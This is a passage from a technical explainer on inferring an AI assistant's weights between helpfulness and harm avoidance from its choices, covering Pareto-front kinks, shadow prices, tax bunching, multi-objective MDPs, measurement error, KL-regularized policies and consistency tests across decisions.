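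Chambers and Färe (2008), in *A "calculus" for data envelopment analysis*, illustrate the problem with a single firm that turns one unit of input into one unit of output and can scale down but not up. Infinitely many lines support the frontier at that point, with slopes from 0 to 1, and each slope is a candidate for the price of the input in terms of output. Other researchers had suggested rules for selecting one price from this range. Chambers and Färe instead let the price depend on whether the firm is gaining input or giving it up. An extra unit of input would add no output, so the firm should pay nothing for it. Giving up its one unit would lose the firm one unit of output, so it should demand one unit of output in return. Only two of the supporting prices therefore matter for a decision about this input, a unique buying price of 0 and a unique selling price of 1.

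Chambers and Färe call these prices "willingness to pay" and "willingness to accept", but both follow from the technology alone, not from anyone's preferences. In the terms of the previous subsections, they are rates of transformation in the two directions. Chambers and Färe also prove the general version of the adding-up result above, which is that the sum of the prices for separate inputs is only a lower bound on the price of the bundle.

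*Differential Characteristics of Efficient Frontiers in Data Envelopment Analysis* uses a theorem about the directional derivative of an optimal value, which is the rate at which the best result changes as the problem's data move in a given direction. This approach covers the entire frontier, including its extreme points, and the paper constructs linear programs for the calculation. *Marginal values and returns to scale for nonparametric production frontiers* (Podinovski, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to a much larger class of frontiers.

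*Alternative Trade-Offs in Data Envelopment Analysis* (Mirzaei, Kordrostami and colleagues, 2016) describes a simpler procedure that needs only a small step h. The analyst raises one quantity by h, uses a linear program to find the best value of a second quantity while keeping the rest at least as good as before, and divides the change in the second quantity by h. Using −h gives the rate on the other side. For B, raising helpfulness by 1 gives a rate of −2, while lowering it by 1 gives a gain of 0.25 in the other quantity, which is a rate of −0.25.

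The step has to be small enough to stay on the same flat piece of the front. If the observer allowed helpfulness to fall by 50 points, the best harm avoidance would still be A's 90, and the apparent rate would be 10/50 = 0.2, below the true 0.25. If the observer required helpfulness to rise by 25 points, there would be no solution, because no policy scores above 80 on helpfulness.

Decision-makers often care about long moves that cross a kink. Marginal rates are valid only for very small changes, or small finite ones, according to *Theoretical perspectives of trade-off analysis using data envelopment analysis* (2006), which develops methods for larger changes. Suppose the assistant starts from an even mix of A and B, with scores (40, 85), and its developers want 30 more points of helpfulness. The move passes B after 20 points and continues toward C, ending at (70, 60). Harm avoidance falls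 by 25 points, rather than the 7.5 points calculated from the starting rate of 0.25.

Mirzaei and colleagues show how much the direction can matter with an example of seven units, each using two inputs to produce one output. Four flat pieces of the frontier meet at one of the units, which uses inputs of 0.90 and 1.63 to produce 0.65. To raise output to 0.75, it can increase both inputs, to about 1.14 and 1.70, or reduce the first to about 0.82 and increase the second to about 2.12. Both results are on the frontier, so the extra input required isn't determined until somebody specifies how the two inputs should move.

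Reading the rates this way assumes that the starting point is on the Pareto front. Mirzaei and colleagues also apply their method to 81 Brazilian hydropower plants, scored on availability, repair time and failure rate, and their model classifies ten as efficient. For nine of those ten, they report that availability could rise while repair time and failure rate both fell. That would improve every score, so the numbers aren't tradeoff rates in the Pareto sense. By their figures, one of the nine plants has an availability of 87%, an average repair time of 315 hours and 1.51 failures per hour of operation. Another plant in the same data is better on all three, with 96%, 1.1 hours and 0.26. The sign of a computed rate is worth checking before its size, because a gain on one principle should come with a loss on another.

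### Shadow prices: why software may print only one

An observer will often compute these rates with a linear programming solver, which reports a shadow price for each constraint. The shadow price is supposed to be the rate at which the best result changes as the constraint's limit changes. At a kink there are two such rates, and the solver may report only one.

The rates at B make a small example. Let a, b and c be the shares of conversations in which the assistant follows A, B and C. The observer asks for the highest harm avoidance with helpfulness of at least 60:

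maximize 90a + 80b + 40c

subject to 20a + 60b + 80c ≥ 60 and a + b + c = 1, with no negative shares.

The solution is b = 1, so the assistant always follows B. This solution is degenerate, meaning that more conditions hold with equality than are needed to determine it. Three would be enough for the three unknowns, but four hold: the helpfulness limit, the total of 1, a = 0 and c = 0. The solver has to pick a basis, a set of variables from which it calculates the solution and the tradeoff rate for the helpfulness limit. The rate is −0.25 if the basis consists of a and b, and −2 if it consists of b and c. Both bases give the same solution, and both rates pass the solver's test for optimality, as does every rate in between.

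Suppose the solver prints −0.25 and the developers raise the minimum helpfulness from 60 to 70. They would expect harm avoidance to fall from 80 to 77.5, but it falls to 60.

*Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) gives the correct rule. Each optimal solution of the dual problem (a companion linear program whose variables are the prices) supplies one possible price. The right price is the lowest of these for an increase in the limit and the highest for a decrease. In the example, the possible prices are the negatives of the weight ratios that support B, so the dual solutions contain the same information as the supporting set. The rule gives −2 for an increase and −0.25 for a decrease.

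Ho demonstrates the error with an older solver, LINDO, on a cost-minimization problem with four variables and three minimum requirements. LINDO printed a price of 0 for the first requirement. That price is correct if the requirement falls, but raising it from 8 to 8.1 adds 1.8 to a cost of 254, a rate of 18 per unit. For the third requirement, LINDO printed a price with a magnitude of 13.5, which is correct for an increase, but lowering that requirement doesn't reduce the cost.

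A solver's sensitivity report lists how far each limit can rise or fall before the current basis stops being valid. Ho proves that the reported shadow price is correct in any direction where this allowance is above zero. Where the allowance is zero, the price may be wrong, but the rate can be computed by changing the limit slightly in that direction, solving again and comparing the two results.

In *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming: just be careful!*, Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997) described the problems that standard software can cause. They tested three ways of doing a complete analysis on a large oil refinery model and found them practical. The issue also comes up with newer software. On the support forum of Gurobi, a commercial solver, a user asked why the same model gave different dual prices, and someone replied that degeneracy was the cause.

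### People at kinked tax schedules

Income taxes provide a test with real people, because a tax bracket creates a kink. Suppose income is untaxed up to a threshold and taxed at 16% above it. A worker keeps all of each extra dollar below the threshold and 84 cents of each extra dollar above it. The worker is trading off after-tax income against freedom from work, and the rate of transformation between them changes at the threshold.

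A worker who stops exactly at the threshold must value the effort of earning another dollar at between 84 cents and a dollar. If the value were below 84 cents, the worker would earn more, and if it were above a dollar, the worker would earn less. People with different abilities and tastes should therefore end up at the same income, creating a spike in the income distribution that economists call bunching. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, describe the people in the spike as having indifference curves that are not tangent to the budget line. Tangency is the usual condition for reading a person's rate of substitution off the line's slope.

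Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked for such spikes in US tax returns. He found clear bunching around the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a cash benefit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found it at the threshold where income tax begins, and at no other kink. So some people do gather at kinks, but we can't assume they will at any given one. Saez also notes that a simple model of tax evasion could explain the bunching among the self-employed, who may be adjusting the income they report rather than how much they work.

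He used the size of the spikes to estimate the elasticity of reported income, the percentage by which it rises when the share of an extra dollar that people keep rises by 1%. The more responsive people are, the more of them should bunch at the threshold. In the standard model, when the tax rate jumps from 0 to 16%, the people who bunch are those who would otherwise have earned up to about 3% above the threshold if the elasticity is 0.17, about 7% if it is 0.4, and about 15% if it is 0.8.

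A spike of a given size can come from a narrow band of incomes with many people per dollar or a wide band with fewer. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) prove that for any positive elasticity, some distribution of preferences reproduces the observed incomes exactly, including those away from the kink. They give three distributions of preferences, for elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, that all produce the same distribution of incomes. A spike does show that the elasticity is above zero, because people who didn't respond to the tax rate would have no reason to stop at the threshold.

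To get a single estimate, Saez in effect assumed that the density of preferences is linear across the people who bunch. Defenders of the method argue that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough interval. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this argument is circular, because the length of the interval depends on the elasticity the method is supposed to estimate.

They also reworked the case of married couples filing jointly in the 1960s, at the threshold where the tax rate rose from 0 to 16% on average. Saez's preferred estimate there was 0.170. Because people rarely hit a threshold exactly, researchers leave out a range of incomes around it when they estimate what the distribution would otherwise look like. Blomquist and colleagues varied that range and replaced the straight line with a weaker assumption, that the density between the two edges of the range stays between its values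 at those edges:

| Range left out around the threshold | Straight-line estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±$1,000 | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.144 |
| ±$2,000 | 0.157 | 0 | 0.385 |
| ±$3,000 | 0.335 | 0 | 0.908 |
| ±$4,000 | 0.390 | 0 | 1.516 |

Every row uses the same data. Even the weaker assumption is a guess about people whose preferences the tax returns don't reveal, and without it there would be no upper bound.

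Bertanha and colleagues reach the same negative result, then show that the choice of assumptions matters more in some cases than in others. For unmarried self-employed recipients of the tax credit, different assumptions gave similar elasticities. For married ones, the straight-line method gave 0.77, a model that also used personal characteristics gave 0.55, and a limit on how steeply the density can change gave a lower bound of 0.48. Under a formula from earlier work by Saez, an elasticity of 0.77 implies an optimal top tax rate of 37%, and 0.48 implies 48%.

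These economists had tens of thousands of tax returns per year from people facing the same kink. An observer of the assistant has only one agent at B and no distribution. More agents at the same kink wouldn't solve the problem, since each would add its own unknown rate. Varying the menu can help. Blomquist and colleagues cite an earlier proof by two of them that economists can recover the elasticity if people face different tax schedules while the distribution of their preferences stays the same.

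## How to tell a real kink from one made by sampling or measurement

Economists know that the kinks at tax thresholds exist because the thresholds are set by law. An observer of an AI assistant usually has only a few measured scores, and joining them with straight lines produces corners even if the front is smooth. The observer should therefore check whether the front really has a corner at a choice before drawing conclusions from the range of weights that support it.

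### Where real kinks come from

The simplest source of a real kink is a finite set of options. If the assistant can follow only A, B, C or mixtures of them, B is a real kink.

Hard limits create kinks even when the options are continuous. Suppose the assistant can reach any point of the quarter disc, but its developers forbid policies that score below 80 on harm avoidance. The front now ends at (60, 80). Only w = 3/7 supported that point before the rule, but now every w from 3/7 to 1 does, because the rule excludes the more helpful points that higher weights would otherwise select.

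Two limits can also produce a kink in the middle of a front. Suppose a shortage of one resource limits harm avoidance plus 0.25 times helpfulness to 95, and a shortage of another limits harm avoidance plus 2 times helpfulness to 200. The assistant reaches both limits at (60, 80). The front bends there exactly as it does at B, and the same weight ratios, from 0.25 to 2, support the point.

### Decision processes with finitely many states

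In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly picks an action, and the current state and action determine the rewards and the probability of each next state. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) studied processes with finitely many states and actions in which later rewards count for less. They proved that every vertex of the polytope of achievable scores comes from a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Neighboring vertices belong to policies that differ in a single state, except in cases of measure zero that require exact coincidences among the rewards and transition probabilities.

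The points on an edge come from mixing the actions of the two policies at its ends. If those policies differ in one state, the scores of the mixtures trace a straight line. If they differ in several states, the scores trace a curve in almost every process, so they can't form an edge.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, reached a similar result for long-run averages. The shares of time the agent spends taking each action in each state satisfy a set of linear equations and can't be negative, so they fill a polytope. At a corner, as many shares as possible are zero, which leaves one action per state, and the policies at neighboring corners choose different actions in exactly one state. Each score is a linear function of the shares, so the front is continuous and piecewise linear. The proof assumes that, under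 any fixed policy, the system ends up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts.

Random mixing fills in the edges between vertices but doesn't remove the vertices, because no mixture of other policies can reproduce them. To reach a point on an edge, the agent only has to randomize in the one state where the two policies differ, but the odds depend on how often each policy visits that state. If the first policy spends 10% of its time there and the second spends 30%, then by Luo and Pappas's formula the agent should take the first policy's action on only 25% of its visits to get the even average of their scores. If the agent can't randomize, the edges disappear and efficient points inside dents can appear, which is why *Robust Markov Decision Processes* defines the front relative to a class of permitted policies.

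Luo and Pappas analyzed a sensor that tracks a two-link robot arm and sends its estimates over an unreliable channel, where each message gets through with probability 0.3. The two quantities to minimize are the average error at the receiver and the share of time steps in which the sensor transmits. If each transmission carries a fixed penalty λ, the best policy is to transmit whenever the time since the last successful update has reached some threshold. The same threshold is best for every λ between 108.7 and 178.1.

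Those two numbers are the local tradeoff rates at that vertex. Near it, transmitting in one more time step out of a hundred would reduce the error by about 1.09, while transmitting in one fewer would increase it by about 1.78. Somebody who saw only the sensor's behavior could tell only that the weight on transmission relative to error lies between those two rates. Luo and Pappas computed the front exactly, so sparse sampling can't be the cause of this kink. They also tried a penalty that rises along an S-shaped curve as the sensor transmits more often. The best policy then fell on an edge, so an agent on an edge may be following some rule other than a fixed set of weights.

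If a process is small and fully known, the observer can check a vertex exactly. Li and colleagues prove that a vertex has the same neighbors on the whole polytope as it has among the policies that differ from it in one state. In the earlier toy problem with 10 states and 4 actions, only 10 × 3 = 30 of the million or so deterministic policies differ from a given one in a single state, and comparing a vertex with those 30 gives the full range of weights that support it. Li and colleagues' method for finding the front moves from vertex to vertex this way, and it recovered every face in test problems with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three rewards.

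A real kink can be very narrow. Suppose an assistant receives ten equally common kinds of request and either answers or refuses each kind. Answering any kind adds the same amount of helpfulness, but the harm avoidance lost per point of helpfulness gained is 0.2 for the first kind, 0.4 for the second, and so on up to 2. An agent whose weight ratio is between 1 and 1.2 answers the first five kinds and refuses the rest. At the neighboring kinks, an agent answers one kind more or one kind fewer. With a thousand kinds of request spread evenly over the same rates, each kink would span a range of weight ratios just 0.002 wide, and no realistic measurement could distinguish the front from a smooth curve.

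Language models face far more than a thousand situations, so a finite number of states doesn't by itself make wide kinks likely. A kink as wide as B's requires a gap in what the assistant can do, where no available change in its behavior trades one objective for the other at a rate between 0.25 and 2.

### False kinks from sparse sampling

Suppose an observer measures the smooth rim of the quarter disc at only three points, 30, 45 and 60 degrees from the helpfulness axis. The scores are about (86.6, 50), (70.7, 70.7) and (50, 86.6). Moving from the middle point to the first gains 15.9 points of helpfulness and loses 20.7 points of harm avoidance, a rate of 1.30 points of harm avoidance per point of helpfulness. The rate toward the third point is 0.77. If the observer treats these three points as the only options, the middle one appears to be optimal for any weight ratio from 0.77 to 1.30,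 although on the true front it is optimal only for a ratio of 1.

The mistake is to leave out rivals, each of which would have added an inequality. With neighbors at 40 and 50 degrees, the range shrinks to 0.92–1.09, and with neighbors at 44 and 46 degrees, it shrinks to 0.98–1.02. B's range doesn't shrink like this because the edges meeting there are straight. To test for a kink, the observer can sample more densely around the chosen point and see whether the range keeps shrinking or settles, as it would at a kink.

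The most useful places to sample are the two ends of the apparent range, which are the corner weights from the search method described earlier. On the quarter disc, finding the best point at the ratios 0.77 and 1.30 gives two new points, at 52.5 and 37.5 degrees, which narrow the range to 0.88–1.14. Another round narrows it to 0.94–1.07. For B, the same step finds nothing better than A, B and C.

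A point on a smooth front can be nearly optimal over a wide range of weights, so it helps to compare the scores themselves and not just the weighted sums. At a weight ratio of 1.2, the best point on the disc is about (76.8, 64.0). It differs from (70.7, 70.7) by more than 6 points on each principle, but its weighted sum is only 0.3 points higher.

An observer who can set the weights and retrain can test for a kink more directly by varying the weights and watching the scores. The scores change gradually on a smooth front, but at a vertex they stay constant over a range of weights and then jump, as they would from B to C at w = 2/3.

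No finite sample can rule out a tightly rounded corner. If the front turned from one slope to the other within half a point of B, samples one point apart would look the same as samples from a true kink. A careful report therefore gives the sample spacing at which the range of weights supporting B stopped shrinking. The difference rarely matters in practice, because with a corner that tight, the agent's scores would hardly change across that range of weights.

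### Errors in the scores

Denser sampling would settle most cases if the scores were exact, but evaluators estimate them from a limited number of responses. Suppose each score could be off by up to 2 points, so the difference between two scores could be off by up to 4. The lower end of B's range comes from a gain of 10 points and a loss of 40, so it could be from 6/44 to 14/36, or 0.14 to 0.39. The upper end could be from 36/24 to 44/16, or 1.5 to 2.75. B looks like a kink in every case, but its width is quite uncertain.

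An error in B's own scores moves both ends of the range. If the evaluators rate B's harm avoidance at 82 instead of 80, the range widens from 0.25–2 to 0.2–2.1, and a rating of 78 narrows it to 0.3–1.9. A kink therefore looks wider when evaluators overrate the chosen point and narrower when they overrate its rivals.

The same errors do far more damage when the points are close together. The table shows the apparent range for the point at 45 degrees on the quarter disc, where the true ratio is 1:

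| Spacing | Exact scores | Both scores 1 point too high | Both scores 1 point too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 0.77–1.30 | 0.69–1.46 | 0.86–1.17 |
| 5 degrees | 0.92–1.09 | 0.66–1.52 | none |
| 1 degree | 0.98–1.02 | 0.10–10 | none |

The range in the third column widens as the samples get denser. "None" means that the inequalities contradict one another, so the point seems to lie in a dent. At a spacing of 5 degrees, the front bulges only 0.27 points on each score beyond the straight line between the two neighbors, so a larger error can hide the bulge completely.

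Halving the spacing reduces the bulge to about a quarter, so the scores must be four times as precise. That takes about 16 times as many test prompts. If a model's scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4. Reducing that to 0.27 would take about 5,500 prompts. Testing all the models on the same prompts helps, because part of the error cancels when the observer subtracts one model's scores from another's.

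Distant points on the straight edges give the best estimates of the two rates at a suspected vertex, because errors affect those estimates least. The nearby points are best used only to check that nothing better lies in between.

Researchers often score many candidate models and keep those that no other candidate dominates, which also adds bias. A candidate with lucky scores is more likely to be kept, so the kept points tend to look better than they are, and their weight ranges tend to look too wide. *VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which merges models trained on different values, uses 50 prompts per dataset for selecting models and a separate 200 for testing. Separate test prompts remove this bias from the final scores, but not the ordinary error.

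Results also vary between training runs. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) trains a small GPT-2 model to write longer and more positive text, and shows the standard deviation over eight trials. Testing one trained model on more prompts can't reveal this variation.

### What published fronts of language models can show

Published fronts for language models usually rest on few points. *MATO* (2026), which compares ways of steering a model between helpfulness and humor, moves the weight from 1 to 0 in six settings, 0.2 apart. It describes the fronts of three training-based methods as smooth. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) varies its two weights from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and for three objectives it plots only a representative subset of the weight vectors to keep the figure readable. Xu and colleagues sample their coefficients uniformly between 0 and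 1, but these are proportions for merging the parameters of several models and needn't equal the reward weights that would support the result.

Six weights are too few to locate a kink. If the true front were the quarter disc and a researcher used the six weights from *MATO*, every weight from 0.31 to 0.50 would appear to support the point found at w = 0.4. That false range is about as wide as the step between the weights.

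The main reason for using so few points is the compute needed to train a separate model for every weight vector, which is the standard approach. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, instead train one model that reads the weights from its prompt, with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Training took about 9 GPU hours, a tenth of what separate models needed. Such a model can be used to draw a front with hundreds of points by changing the weights in the prompt.

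Sampling more points from one model still may not reveal the true front. Lee and colleagues show that the front's shape depends on which weights the model was trained on. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it made the front collapse for humor and helpfulness. Training mostly on extreme weights restored it. A cluster of nearly identical scores can therefore mean that the model never learned to respond to those weights. To rule this out, a researcher can train a separate model at one or two of those weights and check whether it gets the same scores.

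### How a penalty for change can reveal the weights

Many of these methods include something else that removes kinks, a penalty for departing from a reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the responses the policy gives, of log(policy's probability / reference probability). It is zero only if the two models behave identically. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

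average weighted score − β × KL(π, reference).

With s(y) as the weighted score of response y, the solution is

π*(y) = reference(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) derives this formula and notes that the solution is unique, because the objective is strictly concave when β is positive. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) has a shorter argument. Rearranging the formula gives s(y) = β log(π*(y)/reference(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any policy q leaves

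β log Z − β × KL(q, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals π*.

Now suppose that β is 10 and that the reference model chooses among A, B and C with equal probability. At w = 0.4, their weighted scores are 62, 72 and 56. At w = 0.5, they are 55, 70 and 60. The formula gives these shares of conversations:

| w | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
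| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

B's share barely moves, but the ratio of C to A triples. Without the penalty, both weights would lead to B every time. With it, the small shares of A and C reveal the weight. Dividing C's formula by A's cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

log(C's share / A's share) = (110w − 50)/10,

so w = (50 + 10 × log(C's share / A's share))/110. At w = 0.4, a thousand observed conversations would determine w with a standard error of about 0.01. The average scores move as well, from about (53, 77) to (59, 72). Both of these points lie inside the triangle, so mixtures of A, B and C dominate them. The inequalities for exact optima on the front no longer apply to such an assistant.

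Every pair of responses gives one linear equation: the difference between their values of log(policy's probability / reference probability) equals the weighted sum of the differences between their scores, divided by β. The observer can solve for the weights if the pairs differ in enough independent ways. If every pair differed by the same amount on both principles, for example, w would cancel out of every equation, and the observer couldn't find it from any number of pairs.

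In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) use the same relationship to predict the result of training on a new reward without doing the training. They write the new reward as a weighted combination of old ones and estimate the weights by regression on a sample of scored responses. The regression recovers the true weights if the new reward really is such a combination and no old reward's scores are a combination of the others'. Before running the regression, they subtract each prompt's average score, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the best policy.

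To infer the weights from behavior, the observer needs several further pieces of information:

- The value of β matters if there are few alternatives. With only A and B available, w = 0.4 with β = 10 gives the same odds as w = 0.3 with β = 5. With C available too, there are two equations for two unknowns, and the observer can solve for both. This works only if the observer knows the scale of the scores used in training. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out, multiplying the rewards and β by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged.
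- The reference model matters just as much. If it had chosen A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, an observer who assumed equal shares and compared A with B would infer w = 0.26 when the truth was 0.4.
- The formula describes exact optima, trained with one fixed set of weights. Hamidieh and colleagues note that real models have limited capacity and imperfect training, so they work with the rewards that the trained policies actually represent. Some training recipes also discard the scale of the reward, so the effective β may differ from the one the developers set.

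In their experiments, they trained 20 small models, each on a different automatic reward, such as vocabulary diversity or readability, and measured how far each model's probabilities had moved from the reference. These changes varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Different combinations of the 20 rewards can therefore produce almost the same policy, and small errors would greatly change the separate weights inferred from that policy.

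Problems with many steps add another ambiguity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with a related term that rewards randomness, infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy. You can get from one to another by adding any function of the current state and subtracting its expected discounted value at the next state. An observer who knows the separate rewards and has to infer only the weights has a much easier problem, unless changing the weights happens to change the total reward in exactly this way. This ambiguity doesn't arise if evaluators score only complete responses, because each response then counts as a single choice.

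The kink returns as the regularization penalty shrinks. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) observes that a regularized policy gives every action some positive probability, and that the problem becomes the unregularized one as the regularization goes to zero. With β = 1 and w = 0.4, the assistant would follow A in about one conversation out of 22,000 and C even more rarely, so anyone who watched a few hundred conversations would see only B. But a developer who can read the model's probabilities could still work out the weight.

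Setting the model to always take its most probable option can also hide the weight. An assistant trained with β = 10 and equal reference shares would then follow B at every w between 0.2 and 2/3, the same range as without the penalty.

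## How to test whether one set of weights fits several decisions

The choice of B is consistent with any w from 0.2 to 2/3. If the agent has global weights, meaning that one weight vector governs all its decisions, its other decisions can narrow that range. They can also be evidence against global weights, if no single weight vector fits all the agent's choices.

Suppose the agent that chose B later considers two updates to the assistant. It accepts the first, an even trade that gains 20 points of helpfulness and loses 20 points of harm avoidance, but refuses the second, a two-for-one trade that gains 10 points of helpfulness and loses only 5 points of harm avoidance.

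### What it takes to carry a weight over

B's supporting set describes one choice from one menu. To apply the same weights to the two updates, the observer must make three further assumptions.

A point of helpfulness must represent the same amount in every decision. If the evaluators scored helpfulness out of 200 for the favorable trade and out of 100 for everything else, the trade's gain of 10 points would equal only 5 points on the other scale, and refusing it would look much more reasonable.

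The decisions must also be additive, meaning that the agent's total score on each principle is the sum of what each decision contributes. Accepting one update then doesn't change how much another raises or lowers each score.

Finally, one set of weights can fit several decisions only if a point on each objective is worth the same anywhere on its scale. If an agent cares a great deal about raising harm avoidance from 20 to 30 but very little about raising it from 80 to 90, no single weight fits both changes.

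Under these assumptions, an agent with global weights maximizes w × total helpfulness + (1 − w) × total harm avoidance, and the observer can test each decision separately. How often a decision comes up doesn't matter, because frequency multiplies its gains and losses by the same factor.

### Intersecting the ranges

Accepting the even trade requires 20w ≥ 20(1 − w), so w must be at least 0.5. Refusing the cheap trade requires 10w ≤ 5(1 − w), so w can be at most 1/3. The observer keeps only the weights that satisfy every condition so far:

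| Decision | Weights that fit it | Weights still left |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses B over A and C | 0.2 to 2/3 | 0.2 to 2/3 |
| Accepts +20 helpfulness for −20 harm avoidance | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2/3 |
| Refuses +10 helpfulness for −5 harm avoidance | 0 to 1/3 | none |

The choice of B is compatible with either of the other decisions. The two trades conflict with each other because the agent gave up a full point of harm avoidance per point of helpfulness in one and refused to give up half a point in the other. If helpfulness in the refused trade had been scored out of 200, the refusal would be consistent with any w up to 0.5, and w = 0.5 would fit all three decisions.

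With two principles, the weights that support each decision form an interval, so if no weight fits all the decisions, some pair of them conflicts. With three principles, checking pairs isn't enough. Suppose an agent accepts a trade that gains 3 points on the first principle and loses 2 on each of the others. Since the weights sum to 1, this requires 3w₁ ≥ 2(1 − w₁), so w₁ must be at least 0.4. If the agent also accepts the corresponding trades in favor of the second and third principles, w₂ and w₃ must be at least 0.4 too. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but all three would require the weights to sum to at least 1.2.

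For larger problems, the observer can put the inequalities from all the decisions into one linear program and check whether any weight vector satisfies them. If none does and there are d principles, Helly's theorem, a result about convex sets, implies that some group of at most d decisions is already inconsistent, so those decisions are enough to demonstrate the conflict.

Even when the intersection is empty, some weight may nearly fit every decision. If we allow the agent's weighted sum to fall 1.8 points short of the best in each decision, w = 5/11 (about 0.45) fits both trades and the choice of B, so an agent that is only slightly careless could have produced this record. The smallest tolerance that makes some weight fit is worth reporting with the empty intersection, in the units of the scores.

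### What the agent loses when no weight fits

The agent's decisions about the two updates raise helpfulness by 20 points and lower harm avoidance by 20. It could instead have used the even trade in half of its conversations, for (+10, −10), and the two-for-one trade in all of them, for (+10, −5). The total would be (+20, −15), which dominates what the agent did because helpfulness is the same and harm avoidance is 5 points higher. Using the even trade in 60% of conversations would give (+22, −17), which is better on both principles, so we can tell that the agent's decisions were wasteful without knowing its weights.

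By a general theorem in linear algebra, either some weight vector fits all the decisions, or the agent could improve every score at once by reversing some of the decisions in suitable proportions. Many linear programming solvers can report those proportions when no weights fit.

Applying an update to "half of its conversations" requires mixing. If each update is a one-off decision that applies to every conversation or to none, the agent has four possible results: (0, 0), (+10, −5), (+20, −20) and (+30, −25). None dominates another, so the agent's result of (+20, −20) is efficient, but no weights support it because it lies in a dent of the front. Repetition can replace mixing. If each trade comes up twice, the agent can accept the (+20, −20) trade once and the (+10, −5) trade twice for a total of (+40, −30), which dominates the (+40, −40) it would get by repeating its earlier decisions.

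Some conflicts involve waste even without mixing or repetition. The agent that accepted all three trades in the three-principle example ends up one point lower on every principle than if it had refused them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a similar example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and her second only if it is worth at most 2.

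The argument also assumes that the effects of the two trades add up. Suppose instead that both updates weaken the same safeguard, so that the cheap trade lowers harm avoidance by 5 points on its own but by 20 points on top of the even trade. Accepting the even trade half the time and the cheap trade every time would then lower harm avoidance by 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 points and raise helpfulness by 20 points, which is worse than what the agent did. Accepting only the even trade is now the best combination for every w from 0.6 to 2/3. The observer found a conflict only by testing the cheap trade as if the agent had been considering it alone. When decisions interact like this, the observer should list the possible combinations and treat the selection of one as a single choice.

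The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes sweeping claims that inconsistent choices must be dominated, including one from Yudkowsky's essay. If trades are additive and an agent can mix them, it follows from linear algebra that inconsistent choices are dominated. The one-off updates and the shared safeguard show that this can fail without those conditions. Yudkowsky notes that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

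### A hospital administrator's price for a life

Yudkowsky's main example shows what the intersection looks like when an agent is consistent. It concerns Robert, a hospital administrator from a psychology experiment published in 2000. The experimenters asked subjects whether Robert should spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs, and most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question.

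In Yudkowsky's version, Robert has a budget of $100 million and a long list of options. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3, and the transplant costs $1 million and saves 1. Robert doesn't care about money; he wants to save as many lives as possible and counts every life equally.

If he succeeds, he must fund every option below some price per life and reject every option above it. Otherwise he could move money from an expensive option to a cheaper one and save more lives. Every option he funds gives a lower limit on that price, and every option he rejects gives an upper limit. Suppose he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects everything that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between. Then $510,000 and $590,000 both fit all his decisions. As with B, the range is as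 wide as the gap in the available options, although it now comes from many decisions.

The price Robert will pay per life depends on his budget, because every dollar he spends on one option could have saved lives elsewhere. With twice the budget, he might fund options at $800,000 per life. An observer who combined his decisions from a lean year and a rich year would then find no price that fits both, even though Robert saved as many lives as he could in each. He could have saved more in total only if he could have moved money from the rich year to the lean one. An observer should therefore check that all the decisions drew on the same budget before looking for a price that fits them all.

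Yudkowsky adds a caveat about options too large for the budget. An option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but Robert can't afford it. Or he may have $4 million left when the next option would save 15 lives for $5 million, so he saves 8 lives for $4 million instead. He has paid $500,000 per life after passing up an option at about $333,000, and an observer who looked only at cost per life would find a contradiction. The observer should therefore count only rivals that the agent could have taken, including those that would require canceling something else. Saving the 8 lives is the best Robert can do only if freeing another $1 million would mean giving up at least 7 lives elsewhere, the difference between 15 and 8.

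He also cautions that the argument shows only that Robert's behavior fits a consistent price, not that Robert has one in mind. Robert may refuse to think about such a number because it seems taboo, and just rearrange his choices until he can't find a way to save any more lives.

### Value functions that curve

An agent can also fail the test because the value it gives each point isn't constant. Suppose it values a policy by multiplying the two scores, so that a low score on either principle greatly lowers the policy's value. The products for A, B and C are 1,800, 4,800 and 3,200, so it chooses B, and no mixture does better.

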